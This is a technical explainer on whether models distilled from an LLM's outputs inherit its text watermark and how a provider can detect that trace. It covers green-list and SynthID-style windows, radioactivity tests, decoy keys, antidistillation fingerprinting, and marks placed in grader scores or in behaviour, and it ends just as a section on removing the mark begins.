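Once learned, the watermark no longer depends on special sampling software. Lowering the student's temperature made the green-list trace stronger, because the student sampled its most probable words more consistently. The median p-value fell from 7 × 10⁻⁹ at temperature 1 to about 10⁻¹² under greedy decoding.

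When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the distribution-matching students further on ordinary web text, the watermark's trace disappeared from the students' output. The extra training reversed the original process by moving the students back toward the usual word rates. Some of the trace may remain even when it no longer shows in the text. Chang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text hid most of the trace in their students' writing, but a test with access to the weights still detected it.

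### Do students learn SynthID-Text?

The SynthID-Text results from Pan and colleagues seem to show that a two-token window is already too long for a student to learn, but the value of 0.58 could hide a small shift. The same test gave 0.99 without any watermark, where an accurate test should give about 0.5.

Sander and colleagues found clear evidence that a student can learn a watermark with a three-token window. They had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solve mathematics problems with a ten-round SynthID-Text watermark, then fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on 2,408 of the solutions. The p-value for the student was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The evidence was stronger for Gumbel-max, at about 2 × 10⁻²⁵, even though that student trained on fewer solutions. The SynthID-Text watermark did not noticeably affect what the student learned about mathematics. The student scored 75.2% on a standard test,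 compared with 75.5% for a student trained on unmarked solutions and 64.5% before training.

The two groups tested their students on different kinds of text. Sander and colleagues fed the student the solutions it had trained on and recorded its top choice for each next token. A provider could run this test only with the student's weights and the distiller's data. Pan and colleagues used only new text on unrelated subjects, where many of the longer token sequences had never appeared in training.

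Chang and colleagues tested a case between these two. For each SynthID-Text window size, they trained 50 students on watermarked mathematics solutions, then had them solve new problems. With a three-token window, counting favoured tokens flagged 8% of the students, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of students not trained on watermarked text. Giving more weight to high-entropy choices raised this to 22%. A more sensitive test, based on how the student's text would change the weights of a reference model, flagged 96%, so the pattern was present in most students' new solutions even though simple counting usually missed it.

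The habit may be largely confined to the kind of text the student trained on. In a separate experiment with TextSeal and a three-token window, the sensitive test flagged 83% of student models trained on mathematics when they answered new mathematics problems, but only 1% in general chat, which is no better than chance. This could explain much of the difference between Pan's result and Sander's.

Other experiments by Chang and colleagues with TextSeal, also at three tokens, show how much the distiller's choices matter:

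- **Temperature:** When the teacher's temperature fell from 1 to 0.5, detection fell from 99% to 51%. A lower temperature leaves fewer open choices for the watermark to settle, although part of the drop may come from the test, whose reference text stayed at a temperature of 1.
- **Share of marked text:** The test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training solutions had the watermark, and flagged over 90% of students when 75% did.
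- **LoRA rank:** Detection rose from 16% at rank 16 to 100% at rank 512. A student trained with a small LoRA may learn the task without learning much of the watermark.

It is still unclear how well these results apply to Claude. Anthropic says only that its watermark uses "a few words that come before". In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka puts the number at four, one more than the longest window that Pan, Sander or Chang tested. A longer window should make the watermark harder to learn, but a large distiller would have far more text to learn from. The MiniMax campaign collected more than 13 million exchanges, compared with 200,000 in Pan's experiment and about 2,000 in the other two, so each four-word sequence would recur much more often.

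## How can a provider test a suspect model for the trace?

A provider with a watermark key can check whether text came from its own model. Testing a student model is harder because it writes new text, and the watermark appears in that text only faintly, after certain runs of tokens. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed how to detect it in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*.

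### Four kinds of access

The provider's options depend on whether it has the student's weights and whether it knows what the student trained on. If the distiller has published the weights, the provider can run any text through the student and see the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Sander and colleagues call such a student an open model. With a closed model, the provider can only send prompts and read the answers.

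A provider that has identified the distiller's accounts may also have saved everything it sent them, including the texts the student trained on. If the distiller hides behind resellers, the provider has no such record, and Sander and colleagues consider this case the most realistic. Real cases may fall between the two. Anthropic, for example, traced many of the accounts in the February campaigns but may not have found them all.

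To compare the four settings, they had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens in all. The green-list watermark used a two-token window, a δ of 3 and a green list covering a quarter of the vocabulary. They then fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1-7B, on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the pairs were watermarked. The watermark had little effect on the students' abilities, and their average score on four standard tests stayed between 15.5% and 15.9%.

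### Why the ordinary detector is too weak

A provider can have the student generate a lot of text and count the green tokens. The student can only have learned the green lists for windows that appeared in its training data, so the rest of its text adds noise to the count.

Suppose the windows a suspect model has learned make up 2% of its writing, and it picks a green token after them half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Its overall green share rises only from 25% to 25.5%, which a model without the trace would reach by chance in about one of every eight samples of 10,000 tokens. If the provider could score only the 200 tokens that follow the learned windows, it would find about 100 green tokens instead of the expected 50, a result with a probability below one in a trillion for a model without the trace.

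The provider doesn't know exactly which windows the student has learned, but it can make good guesses. If it saved the texts the teacher wrote for the distiller, it uses those. Otherwise, it has the teacher write new watermarked text of the kind the student probably trained on, such as English dialogues. The new text will share many windows with the student's training text.

With an open model, the provider feeds this text through the student, records its top prediction for the next token at every position, and checks whether that token is on the green list for the preceding window. Sander and colleagues call this reading mode. It puts the student in the same contexts in which the teacher's watermark operated, without requiring it to generate any text. Their later SynthID-Text result came from reading mode in the most favourable of the four settings, with the training texts known.

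With a closed model, the provider sends instructions written by the teacher and scores the answers. It counts a token only if the window of tokens before it also appears in the teacher's watermarked text. In one experiment where 1% of the training data was watermarked, this filter lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² after 75,000 tokens. The gain was smaller in another experiment, with 10% watermarked data and ordinary prompts. The average p-value fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ when the provider did not know the training texts. Without the filter, the detector can still find a trace if the student writes enough, but it needs more text and is less reliable. Its highest p-value in ten runs was about 0.01, compared with 0.004 with the filter.

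### Counting each context only once

These p-values are calculated by assuming that the student never trained on the watermarked text. Its output is then unrelated to the key, so each scored token has a 25% chance of being green. If the tokens are also independent, the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a weighted coin. Sander and colleagues use two rules to keep the tokens independent.

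One rule is to score each combination of window and next token only once. A model that was never trained on the provider's outputs might still write "on the other hand" in a thousand answers. If "hand" happens to be green after "the other", counting every occurrence would treat one chance match as a thousand independent ones.

The other rule deals with copying. The paper's example is the text "The weather is nice. The weather is nice." If "nice" is green after "weather is", the student will probably predict it the second time just because the sentence has already appeared. The provider's own watermarked prompt would then make a student that was not trained on watermarked text appear to have been. With a closed model, the test therefore skips any window that appears in the prompt. With an open model, it skips any window that appeared earlier in the text given to the student.

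Leaving out the rule against copying makes the test invalid. For a student trained on unmarked data, the average p-value should be about 0.5. With both rules, it was 0.42 for closed access and 0.46 for open access. Without the rule against copying, it was 0.053 for open access and below 10⁻³⁰ for closed access, which would be overwhelming but false evidence that the student was trained on marked data.

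Older marks based on synonyms have a similar problem. Their tests assume that ordinary text uses each synonym at a fixed rate, which is only roughly true. When Sander and colleagues ran one of these tests on unmarked answers, it gave a non-significant p-value of 0.16 for 100 lines but 9 × 10⁻¹³ for 1,000 lines. With enough text, a small error in the assumed rate produces strong false evidence of a mark.

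### How strong the evidence is

The table gives approximate p-values for the four settings, with the share of the student's fine-tuning data that had the watermark.

| Student | Provider has the training texts | Provider has only similar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | Below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked, and about 10⁻¹⁵ with 10% |
| Closed | Below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | About 10⁻⁵ with 10% marked |

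The provider's saved texts help even if the student trained on only a small share of them. With an open model and 5% marked training data, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when the student had trained on one in a thousand of the saved texts and fell to 10⁻¹⁶ when the student had trained on one in twenty.

These are averages over repeated tests, and individual tests varied. In the one-in-a-thousand case, the exponent averaged −5.8 with a standard deviation of 1.8, so some tests would have missed the 10⁻⁵ mark. The repeated tests used different texts on the same student, so they don't show how much retraining the student would change the result. Sander and colleagues do not present 5% as a general threshold, since the threshold depends on the watermark and the training method.

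They also varied the training, using an open model, similar texts and fully marked data. Each result in the next table comes from only 10,000 scored tokens.

| What changed | Lower or standard setting | Higher or alternative setting |
|---|---|---|
| Student size | 7 billion parameters: 10⁻³² | 13 billion: 10⁻³³ |
| Teacher size | 7 billion parameters: 10⁻³² | 65 billion: 10⁻³² |
| Passes through the data | One: 10⁻²¹ | Four: 10⁻³⁵ |
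| Size of training steps | Standard: 10⁻³² | Ten times larger: 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| Training method | All weights: 10⁻³² | QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA: 10⁻¹¹ |

The student's size made almost no difference to detection, although both students were small by current standards. How closely the student fitted the data mattered much more. The trace was also easier to detect when people had written the unmarked data. With 10% of the data marked, the p-value was 10⁻³² when the rest was human-written and 10⁻¹⁵ when it was machine-written. Sander and colleagues suspect that human text shares fewer token sequences with the watermarked text and so interferes less with what the student learns from that text.

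Longer windows weakened the trace, as in the later experiments. With a closed model, fully marked data and 30,000 scored tokens, the green-list p-value was 10⁻⁴⁴ for a one-token window, 10⁻¹⁰ for two tokens and about 0.04 for four. Aaronson's scheme did a little better at four tokens, with a p-value of about 0.002. Raschka says Claude's watermark uses a four-token window, so a provider in Anthropic's position would probably need much more than 30,000 tokens of text, or a more sensitive test.

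A provider may not know which subject or language the distiller collected. In a test of student models trained on English text, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² in four other languages. The provider can run tests in several subjects and languages and combine their p-values into one with Fisher's method, a standard formula. One very low p-value is enough to make the combined p-value low, even if the other tests show little evidence of the trace.

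### How much a closed model has to write

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, a paper mainly about marks that students learn more readily, give a simple upper limit on the p-value:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of contexts tested, each ending in a different window, and g is the observed share of green tokens after those contexts. For an open model, g is the average probability the student gives to green tokens. For a closed model, the provider samples one token after each context, and g is the fraction that are green. The share expected from a student whose output is unrelated to the key is γ. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by more than a given amount.

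Suppose half of all tokens are green, so γ = 0.5, and the student picks green tokens 51% of the time:

- With n = 10,000, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.01² = −2, so p is about 0.14. This is no real evidence.
- With n = 100,000, the exponent is −20, so p is about 2 in a billion.

The formula understates the provider's evidence, but using it requires no further assumptions about the student. An exact binomial calculation gives about 0.02 in the first case and about one in 8 billion in the second.

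Because the difference is squared, detecting a trace one-tenth as strong takes a hundred times as many contexts. Reaching a p-value of 10⁻⁵ takes about 2,300 contexts with a five-point excess of green tokens, about 58,000 with a one-point excess, and 5.8 million with an excess of a tenth of a point.

Detecting a one-point excess takes about 58,000 contexts, which a provider can run through an open model without generating any text. A closed model has to generate answers, but each answer contains many usable tokens. In the closed-model experiments by Sander and colleagues, about 40% of the generated tokens remained after filtering and removing repeats. At that rate, 58,000 contexts require about 1,400 answers of 100 tokens each. Sander and colleagues estimate that a confident result takes about 1,000 queries, although their main experiments used roughly 10,000. Both numbers are far below the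 millions of exchanges that Anthropic says distillers collected from Claude. For an excess of a tenth of a point, though, the provider would need about 140,000 answers.

The calculation also assumes that the excess stays the same as the student writes more, but it may shrink in practice. The student has learned common windows best, but each combination counts only once, so later text mostly adds rare ones. Chang and colleagues list larger amounts of text among the conditions that make the closed-model test less reliable.

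### Comparing the real key with decoys

Chang and colleagues repeated the closed-model test on a much larger scale. They trained 1,200 students, covering 24 different models, on mathematics solutions with the TextSeal watermark. They then scored about a million tokens from each student, without using the training texts. Their own test reads the same answers but compares them in a different way:

1. The teacher writes solutions under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that it has never used to serve customers.
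2. A small, unrelated model, called the probe, processes each set of solutions. For each set, the software computes the gradient, meaning the direction in which the probe's weights would have to move to make that text more likely.
3. It computes the same kind of gradient for the suspect's answers.
4. It removes the directions that the outputs of 43 ordinary models have in common, since these reflect the task and general habits of language.
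5. It ranks all 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's.

If the suspect never trained on the marked text, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy, so the p-value is the real key's rank divided by 1,000. The table shows the percentage of students that each test detected at a threshold of 0.1%.

| Tokens in the window | Counting favoured tokens | Ranking against decoys |
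|---|---|---|
| One | 29% | 79% |
| Two | 12% | 66% |
| Three | 1.3% | 45% |

The counting test did far worse here than the 2024 results suggest. The conditions were harder because this experiment used a distortion-free watermark and 1,900 training solutions, while the original used a strong green list and 100,000 pairs. Most of the students that the decoy test missed had also failed to learn the mathematics, so they would have been of little use to a distiller.

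A drawback of decoys is that the p-value can never be lower than one divided by the number of keys. Preparing 1,000 keys took about 450 GPU-hours, and testing each suspect took less than two. At that rate, a p-value of 10⁻⁵ would require 100,000 keys and about 45,000 GPU-hours of preparation.

The error rate is also guaranteed only on average over randomly drawn keys, but a provider has one particular key. Chang and colleagues checked each of the 1,000 keys against text from ordinary models, using a 5% threshold. The typical key falsely flagged 4.3% of the samples, but the worst flagged between 23% and 26%, depending on the window. By chance alone, the worst key would rarely have exceeded 13.5%. Before accusing anyone, a provider should test its own key on many models that were not distilled from its own.

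### Detection without a deliberate mark

To find a student trained on Claude's text from before the watermark, Anthropic would have to rely on methods that need no mark.

Membership inference is a way to test whether a model trained on particular texts, typically by checking whether it predicts them unusually well. Sander and colleagues tried this by comparing the teacher's saved outputs with new ones. It worked well with an open student if more than about 2% of the saved texts were used to train it. With no saved texts, it was no better than chance. Xu and colleagues note that, according to surveys, most such methods perform close to chance on the huge datasets used in pretraining.

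Other methods look for a general resemblance to the teacher, so they don't need the training texts. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use an earlier version of the student as a reference:

score = average log-probability under the student − average log-probability under the earlier version

They compute this score for answers from several candidate teachers. Some teachers produce text that is easy for any model to predict, and subtracting the earlier version's result removes this advantage. The teacher whose text the student has moved toward should then have the highest score.

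The method identified the right teacher out of four for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained themselves. Raw likelihood, used without the earlier version, never picked the right teacher for students of two of the three teachers. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models known to be its students. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to rank the true teacher first.

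It does much worse when the true teacher may not be among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues then need a threshold for how far ahead the top candidate must be before they call it distillation. The threshold that worked best on their own students was right 85.5% of the time on those students, but only 53.6% of the time on the public models, where guessing would give 50%. When they set thresholds without using one of the teachers and then tested that teacher's students, five of the 19 tests in which the true teacher was not a candidate falsely accused another model. Thresholds set on other R1 students gave 92.9% accuracy and no false accusations, but a provider seldom has a set of confirmed students to calibrate on.

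The method also needs the student's probabilities for text the tester supplies, which many closed APIs do not offer. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven students. A provider has its own model's full reasoning but usually not that of its rivals' models, so it would struggle to compare its model fairly with other possible teachers.

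*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) tests a suspect model using text alone. It trains two copies of a mixture-of-experts model, one on the teacher's answers and one on the suspect's. Such a model sends each token to a few of its subnetworks, and the method compares which ones the two copies use. The paper reports 100% accuracy on every set of tasks, with R1 as the teacher and versions of a small open model, OLMoE, as the students. But accuracy on these examples doesn't guarantee an error rate for other models. Even a test that flagged none of 50 innocent models could have a false-positive rate of nearly 6%.

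A teacher's natural habits are hard to use as evidence of distillation because nobody knows how often a model that wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs would share them. A watermark avoids this problem because the provider chooses the key at random, and so knows how often such a model would match it by chance, whatever other data the model was trained on.

A tiny p-value doesn't solve this problem. For some students, Rawat and colleagues report a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. This is the chance that the true teacher would come first in all 200 comparisons if each of the four candidates were equally likely to win each one. But a real student is never equally similar to four different models. Even if it had trained on none of them, the comparisons could still consistently favour the one most like its actual training data.

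In the same paper, Rawat and colleagues tested for a habit of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which use unusual Unicode characters more often than most models do. Students trained on o1's answers become better at predicting these characters, and all four such students had p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. Three of Google's Gemma 3 models also had p-values below the usual 5% threshold, one of them 5 × 10⁻¹¹, although the researchers did not expect them to have trained on o1. The effect was larger in the true students, so the researchers consider its size as well as the p-value.

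One partial remedy is to compare the suspect with other models that could show the same resemblance. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) does this for models that handle both images and text. The test measures the teacher's confidence in the suspect's answers, then uses reference models to adjust for easy questions and shared training data. Its error rate still depends on finding reference models that resemble the suspect but were never trained on the teacher's outputs. These may be hard to find because so many current models have been trained on one another's outputs.

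## Can a provider design a mark that students learn more readily?

Students learn an ordinary text watermark only as a side effect. The watermark adds the same δ to the score of every green-list token, even where training on that token would barely change the student, so some of the damage to the text does little to help the student learn the mark. Xu and colleagues propose antidistillation fingerprinting, in which the provider predicts which tokens would do most to teach the student the green list and favours those.

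### Favouring the tokens that teach the most

The provider doesn't know which model the distiller will train, so it uses a proxy student, a small model of its own that stands in for the unknown one. At each step, the software builds a green list from the key and the preceding tokens, as an ordinary watermark does. It also runs the proxy on the same text to get the proxy's next-token distribution, q. It then changes the logit of each token t in proportion to:

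q(t) × (G(t) − L)

Here G(t) is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red, and L is the total probability the proxy gives to green tokens.

Suppose the proxy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the middle one is green. L is then 0.3, and the changes are:

- First token (red): 0.6 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.18
- Middle token (green): 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.21
- Last token (red): 0.1 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.03

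The software multiplies these numbers by a strength setting, λ, and adds them to the teacher's scores before sampling. The changes always sum to zero. Likely green tokens gain the most, likely red tokens lose the most, and the scores of unlikely tokens of either colour hardly change.

Unlikely tokens get only a small boost because training on them does little to make a student favor green tokens. If training raises the middle token's logit by 0.1, the proxy's total green probability rises by about two percentage points. The same logit increase for a green token with a probability of 0.1% raises the total by about 0.01 percentage points.

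Antidistillation fingerprinting differs most from a green list where the teacher is nearly certain. Suppose the teacher and the proxy both give a red token 99% and a green one 1%, at a temperature of 1. A green list with δ = 5 raises the green token to about 60%, which will often put a wrong word in the text. Antidistillation fingerprinting with λ = 64 raises it only to about 3.5%. In the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 example, both methods make the green token almost certain to be chosen. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the teacher's accuracy on mathematics problems was about the same with either setting, roughly 80%.

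### Where the formula comes from

The formula approximates a more expensive calculation that Xu and colleagues took from antidistillation sampling, an earlier method for making outputs less useful to a student. The derivation has four steps:

1. If the proxy trained on token t, its weights would move in the direction that makes t more likely. This direction is the gradient of log q(t).
2. Another gradient gives the direction that would raise the green probability, L, fastest. The inner product of the two gradients measures how much training on t would raise L. A positive value means that t teaches the green list, and a negative value means that t works against it.
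3. Computing this exactly would take a separate backward pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word. Xu and colleagues therefore rewrite the inner product in terms of logits. It then depends on q, the green list and a matrix, K, that records how far a weight change that raises one token's logit also raises another's.
4. They assume that K is a multiple of the identity matrix, so that training moves every logit equally easily and no logit affects another. The inner product then reduces to q(t) × (G(t) − L) minus a term that is the same for every token. Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so the software can drop that term.

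The provider now needs only one forward pass of the proxy per token, but it must still run the proxy alongside the teacher for every marked answer.

The assumption in step 4 holds exactly if the proxy's final layer is the only part that training can change. A distiller normally changes many layers, so training on "overcast" probably makes "cloudy" more likely too. The formula doesn't account for such links between tokens, and experiments are needed to test whether it still picks useful ones.

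### Results on mathematics, dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary green list on three datasets. GSM8K has 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems for training, OASST1 supplied 8,192 conversation prompts, and MBPP supplied 674 short programming tasks. The teachers had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies and students had about 3 billion. Both methods used a two-token window and a green list covering half the vocabulary. The provider tested each student on new answers to the same prompts rather than on the text it had trained on.

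At equal teacher accuracy on GSM8K, the p-value was 0.01 with antidistillation fingerprinting and 0.09 with the green list. The new method also gave a better trade-off on the other two datasets, where quality was measured by the text's likelihood under the unmarked teacher and by whether the code passed its tests.

A p-value of 0.01 is still weak evidence for an accusation. The p-value is this high partly because its formula understates the evidence, and partly because there were less than a tenth as many training examples as in the 2024 radioactivity experiments.

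The proxy does not have to come from the same model family as the student. Xu and colleagues used a Qwen proxy with both Qwen and Llama students, and their method beat the green list for both families when the provider tested on new text. When the provider had the exact training text, the two methods did about equally well on GSM8K for the Llama student. The proxy is therefore most useful when the provider has never seen the student's training data, which is also when the provider most needs help.

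A larger test on GSM8K used 100 marked students for each method and 100 students trained on unmarked text. In the hardest case, the student was a closed Llama model and the provider did not have the text it was trained on. At the strictest threshold, which none of the unmarked students crossed, antidistillation fingerprinting detected 55% of its marked students and the green list detected 24% of its own.

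Both marks in that test lowered the teacher's accuracy. It solved only 67% of the problems with antidistillation fingerprinting and 66% with the green list. As λ rises from 64 to 172 to 384, the teacher's accuracy falls from about 80% to 60% to 40%, and its answers contain more mistakes and repetition. A provider could not serve paying customers a model that fails a third of grade-school problems just to add a mark that goes undetected in nearly half the students.

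Xu and colleagues expect a provider to mark only its answers to requests it suspects of being distillation. The student would then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, so the researchers varied the marked share from 0% to 100%. They used strong settings, at which the teacher's accuracy was 52% with antidistillation fingerprinting and 47% with the green list. Both traces weakened as the marked share fell. Antidistillation fingerprinting left the stronger trace at most shares, but when very little of the data was marked, neither method left much to detect.

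The advantage also held when the student was trained by updating every weight, for either one or three passes through the data, and with two memory-saving forms of LoRA. However, the green list was a weak baseline in these tests, with typical p-values between about 0.18 and 0.76 for closed students.

The student's accuracy fell less than the teacher's. When the proxy and the student were the same model, even a strong fingerprint barely reduced how much mathematics the student learned, while a green list of similar strength reduced it noticeably. This is useful to a provider that doesn't want the distiller to notice the mark.

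The comparison leaves out distortion-free watermarks such as TextSeal, which degrade the text much less. Sander and colleagues found clear traces in students, but their tests used the student's weights and training text, so the results don't show which kind of mark would work better on a closed model. A provider can also keep the same mark and improve the test, as Chang and colleagues did with decoy keys.

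### Marking the scores instead of the text

All these methods need the student to copy the teacher's words. A distiller can avoid that by having the student write its own answers and using the teacher only to grade them, as DeepSeek did with some of its requests to Claude. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the grades.

The provider first chooses some habits that have two equally acceptable forms. In code, a programmer can put text in single or double quotation marks. In mathematics, the last paragraph of a solution can begin with "So" or "Therefore". For each habit, the provider secretly registers one form as the preferred one. It then instructs the grading model to do the following for each answer:

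1. Work out an ordinary score from 0 to 100.
2. If that score is below 60, or the answer doesn't clearly show either form of the habit, return the score unchanged.
3. Otherwise, add 5 points if the answer has the preferred form and subtract 5 if it has the other.
4. Keep the result between 0 and 100, and return only that number.

Each prompt has one assigned habit, so an answer gets at most one adjustment. An adjustment of 5 points up or down can't reverse the order of two answers whose ordinary scores differ by more than 10 points.

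Such a small change can have a large effect because of how the student trains. In GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in these experiments, the student writes 16 answers to each prompt. The software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

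Suppose all 16 programs deserve 80 points, and half of them use double quotes. Without the mark, every result is zero and the student learns nothing from the prompt. The mark raises the programs with double quotes to 85 and lowers the others to 75. The standard deviation is then 5, so the results are +1 and −1, which push the student toward double quotes. A tilt of one point would have the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the tilt. If the programs also differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the push shrinks to about 0.45 in each direction.

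The method works only for habits the student already shows in both forms, since reinforcement learning can't reward an answer the student never writes. Li and colleagues considered 32 pairs of coding habits and found that the main difficulty was getting both forms to arise naturally, at similar quality and length, on the same problem.

The effect is the increase in the share of correct answers with the preferred form, compared with a student trained on unmarked scores. The table shows the results for one habit, averaged over four training runs.

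| Student | Code, two test sets | Mathematics, two test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 17.7 and 33.3 points | 43.6 and 64.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 9.8 and 10.9 points | 6.0 and 11.8 points |

With four habits at once, the average increase was smaller, between 7.6 and 15.4 points across nine combinations of student and grader. The graders included two open Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The largest student, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, learned habits of method instead of form. These included whether to solve a geometry problem with coordinates or by classical reasoning about angles and lines, and whether to count possibilities directly or by inclusion–exclusion, which adds up overlapping groups and subtracts the overlaps. These preferences also appeared on six problem sets that Li and colleagues had not used for training,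 with increases of 8.9 to 19.1 points.

The mark did almost no harm to the students' accuracy. The largest drop in any of the main experiments was 0.3 percentage points, and most students scored slightly higher with the mark than without it. For the 30-billion-parameter student, a tilt of 1 point increased the preferred habits by 4.2 points, a tilt of 2.5 increased them by 11.5, and a tilt of 5 increased them by 15.4. Doubling the tilt to 10 added less than 2 points more and lowered accuracy by about a third of a point.

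To test a suspect model, the provider gives it new problems and has another model, here Claude Opus 5, label the form of each answer. A correct answer counts as +1 if it has the preferred form and −1 if it has the other, and all other answers count as zero. The provider then compares the suspect model's average with the averages of 100 reference models from the same family. Half of the reference models were trained on unmarked scores, and half on scores that favoured unrelated habits.

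All eight marked students scored higher than every reference model. They scored between 6.6 and 8.3 on a scale where 100 means a correct answer in the preferred form every time, while the highest reference scores were 1.15 in one setting and 1.5 in the other. Forty more unmarked models, from other families, all scored below the thresholds. About 400 questions were enough to separate the marked students from the reference models, whereas a faint token watermark can require tens of thousands of contexts.

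The separation is clear, but the samples are small. Eight detections out of eight are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%, and zero false alarms among 40 models are compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 7%. As with decoy keys, the number of reference models also limits how low the p-value can go, here to about 1%.

A larger problem is that the reference models had the same training data as the marked students and much the same training. A real suspect might write "Therefore" because of its own training data, or because another company's grader rewards it. The secret code offers little protection against this, because four habits with two forms each allow only 16 codes, whereas a token watermark's key determines thousands of choices. Li and colleagues want any two registered codes to differ on at least two habits, which allows at most eight providers. More habits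 would help if a student can learn them all.

The experiments also assume that the provider runs the grading service and writes its instructions. A distiller who uses a general chatbot as a grader sends an ordinary prompt containing their own rubric. The provider would have to recognise the request as grading before it could bias the score. Legitimate customers who use the same chatbot to grade essays or compare products would get biased scores too.

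### Marks in what the student does

A provider can also give the teacher a distinctive behaviour and check whether the student adopts it. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) did this using only a system prompt, which told the teacher, Llama-3.3-70B, to answer in full and then ask what the user needed the answer for. The provider needs neither access to the logits nor a proxy.

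They also tried two fainter versions, which marked only about a fifth of the training answers. One used the question, and the other used a sentence of advice with a phrase such as "Worth noting" or "In practice, this works best when". They used LoRA to fine-tune three small models on about 3,000 answers each, and had another model judge the students' replies to 561 new prompts. The students had no system prompt, so any marker in their replies came from training.

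| Model | Question in every answer | Question in a fifth | Advice in a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 17.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma student, 1 billion | 80.9% | 15.5% | 11.7% |
| OLMo student, 1 billion | 73.6% | 32.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen student, 0.8 billion | 41.1% | 16.0% | 7.4% |
| Students of the unmarked teacher | 0% to 1.7% | 0% to 1.7% | 1.5% to 1.8% |

One student, asked for the sum of 3 and 3, gave the answer and added, "What will you be using this calculation for in your project?"

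When a fifth of the answers included the question, the Gemma and Qwen students asked it at close to the teacher's rate, as expected from the arithmetic of fine-tuning. The OLMo student asked it nearly twice as often as its teacher. Yang and colleagues suggest that its training concentrated too heavily on the question's tokens, but they haven't tested this. The figures for the advice sentences are less certain than the others, because the judge agreed less with human raters when the marker was rare.

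Twenty members of the lab rated conversations with the teacher for satisfaction on a five-point scale. The unmarked version averaged 3.55, and the marked versions, which had the marker in a fifth or a half of the replies, averaged between 0.10 lower and 0.20 higher. The strongest transfer came from a teacher instructed to ask a question in every reply. The raters never saw that version and might have found it tiresome. They also did not rate whether the answers were correct.

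A follow-up question is much weaker evidence than a secret key. The unmarked students in the table almost never asked one, but they started as base models, which have had no training as assistants. Many commercial chatbots already end their answers with a question or an offer of more help, so the base rate of this marker is unknown, as it is for a teacher's natural habits.

An arbitrary fact is harder to learn by accident. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, the provider has an assistant model rewrite the teacher's reasoning to include an association between a trigger and a target. The trigger might be an invented term and the target a number it is said to stand for. The provider then gives a suspected student the trigger and checks whether it returns the target. The paper reports reliable detection from a few queries with essentially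 no false alarms. The rewriting must keep the teacher's final answers correct and preserve the student's accuracy, and the association must fit naturally enough into the reasoning to pass a distiller's quality checks.

### A watermark for one subject

The damage from a strong mark matters less if the mark affects only a small part of what the model writes. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, trained models to use a green list when they write in French and to write normally otherwise. On French text, the model learned to match its own original probabilities with the green list applied. On other text, the training penalized it for giving any token more probability than the original model did.

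The mark was designed to identify copies of a model whose weights the owner has released, so it is built into the weights and needs no special sampling software. To test a suspected copy, the owner asks it 1,000 questions in French and counts the green tokens in its answers. At a threshold of 0.1%, the test identified marked models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters every time and never flagged the unmarked originals.

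Scores on standard tests hardly changed, even on a French test, where the 8-billion-parameter model went from 64% to 63%. The quality of the French prose fell much more. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 10, and its average for the same model's French fell from 6.90 to 4.82, compared with 6.86 to 6.64 for general questions and 8.51 to 8.48 for mathematics. A provider that used only multiple-choice and short-answer tests would miss most of the harm to its French-speaking customers.

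Gloaguen and colleagues used a high δ of 4 in these experiments. But 1,000 questions were enough for the test at every strength they tried, down to 0.5, so a provider willing to ask that many could use a weaker mark and damage the French less. Mathematics allows fewer word choices than French, so the test needs more questions. Marking mathematics also lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 61% to 56%.

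These experiments tested copies of the marked model itself, not students trained on its answers. A student would be trained on the mark only if the distiller collected French text, and the results with TextSeal suggest that it would then show the mark mainly in French. A provider trying to catch distillers this way would have to put the mark in a subject they are likely to collect. For the campaigns against Claude, that would mainly mean code, which leaves little room for a mark.

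## Can the trace be removed, forged or picked up by accident?

Pan and colleagues tested how well a distiller who expects a watermark can remove it. They used two small Llama students and the same kind of watermarked training data as in their experiments on window size. They assumed that the distiller can use the API but has no key, detector or access to the teacher's probabilities.

### Removing the mark on purpose

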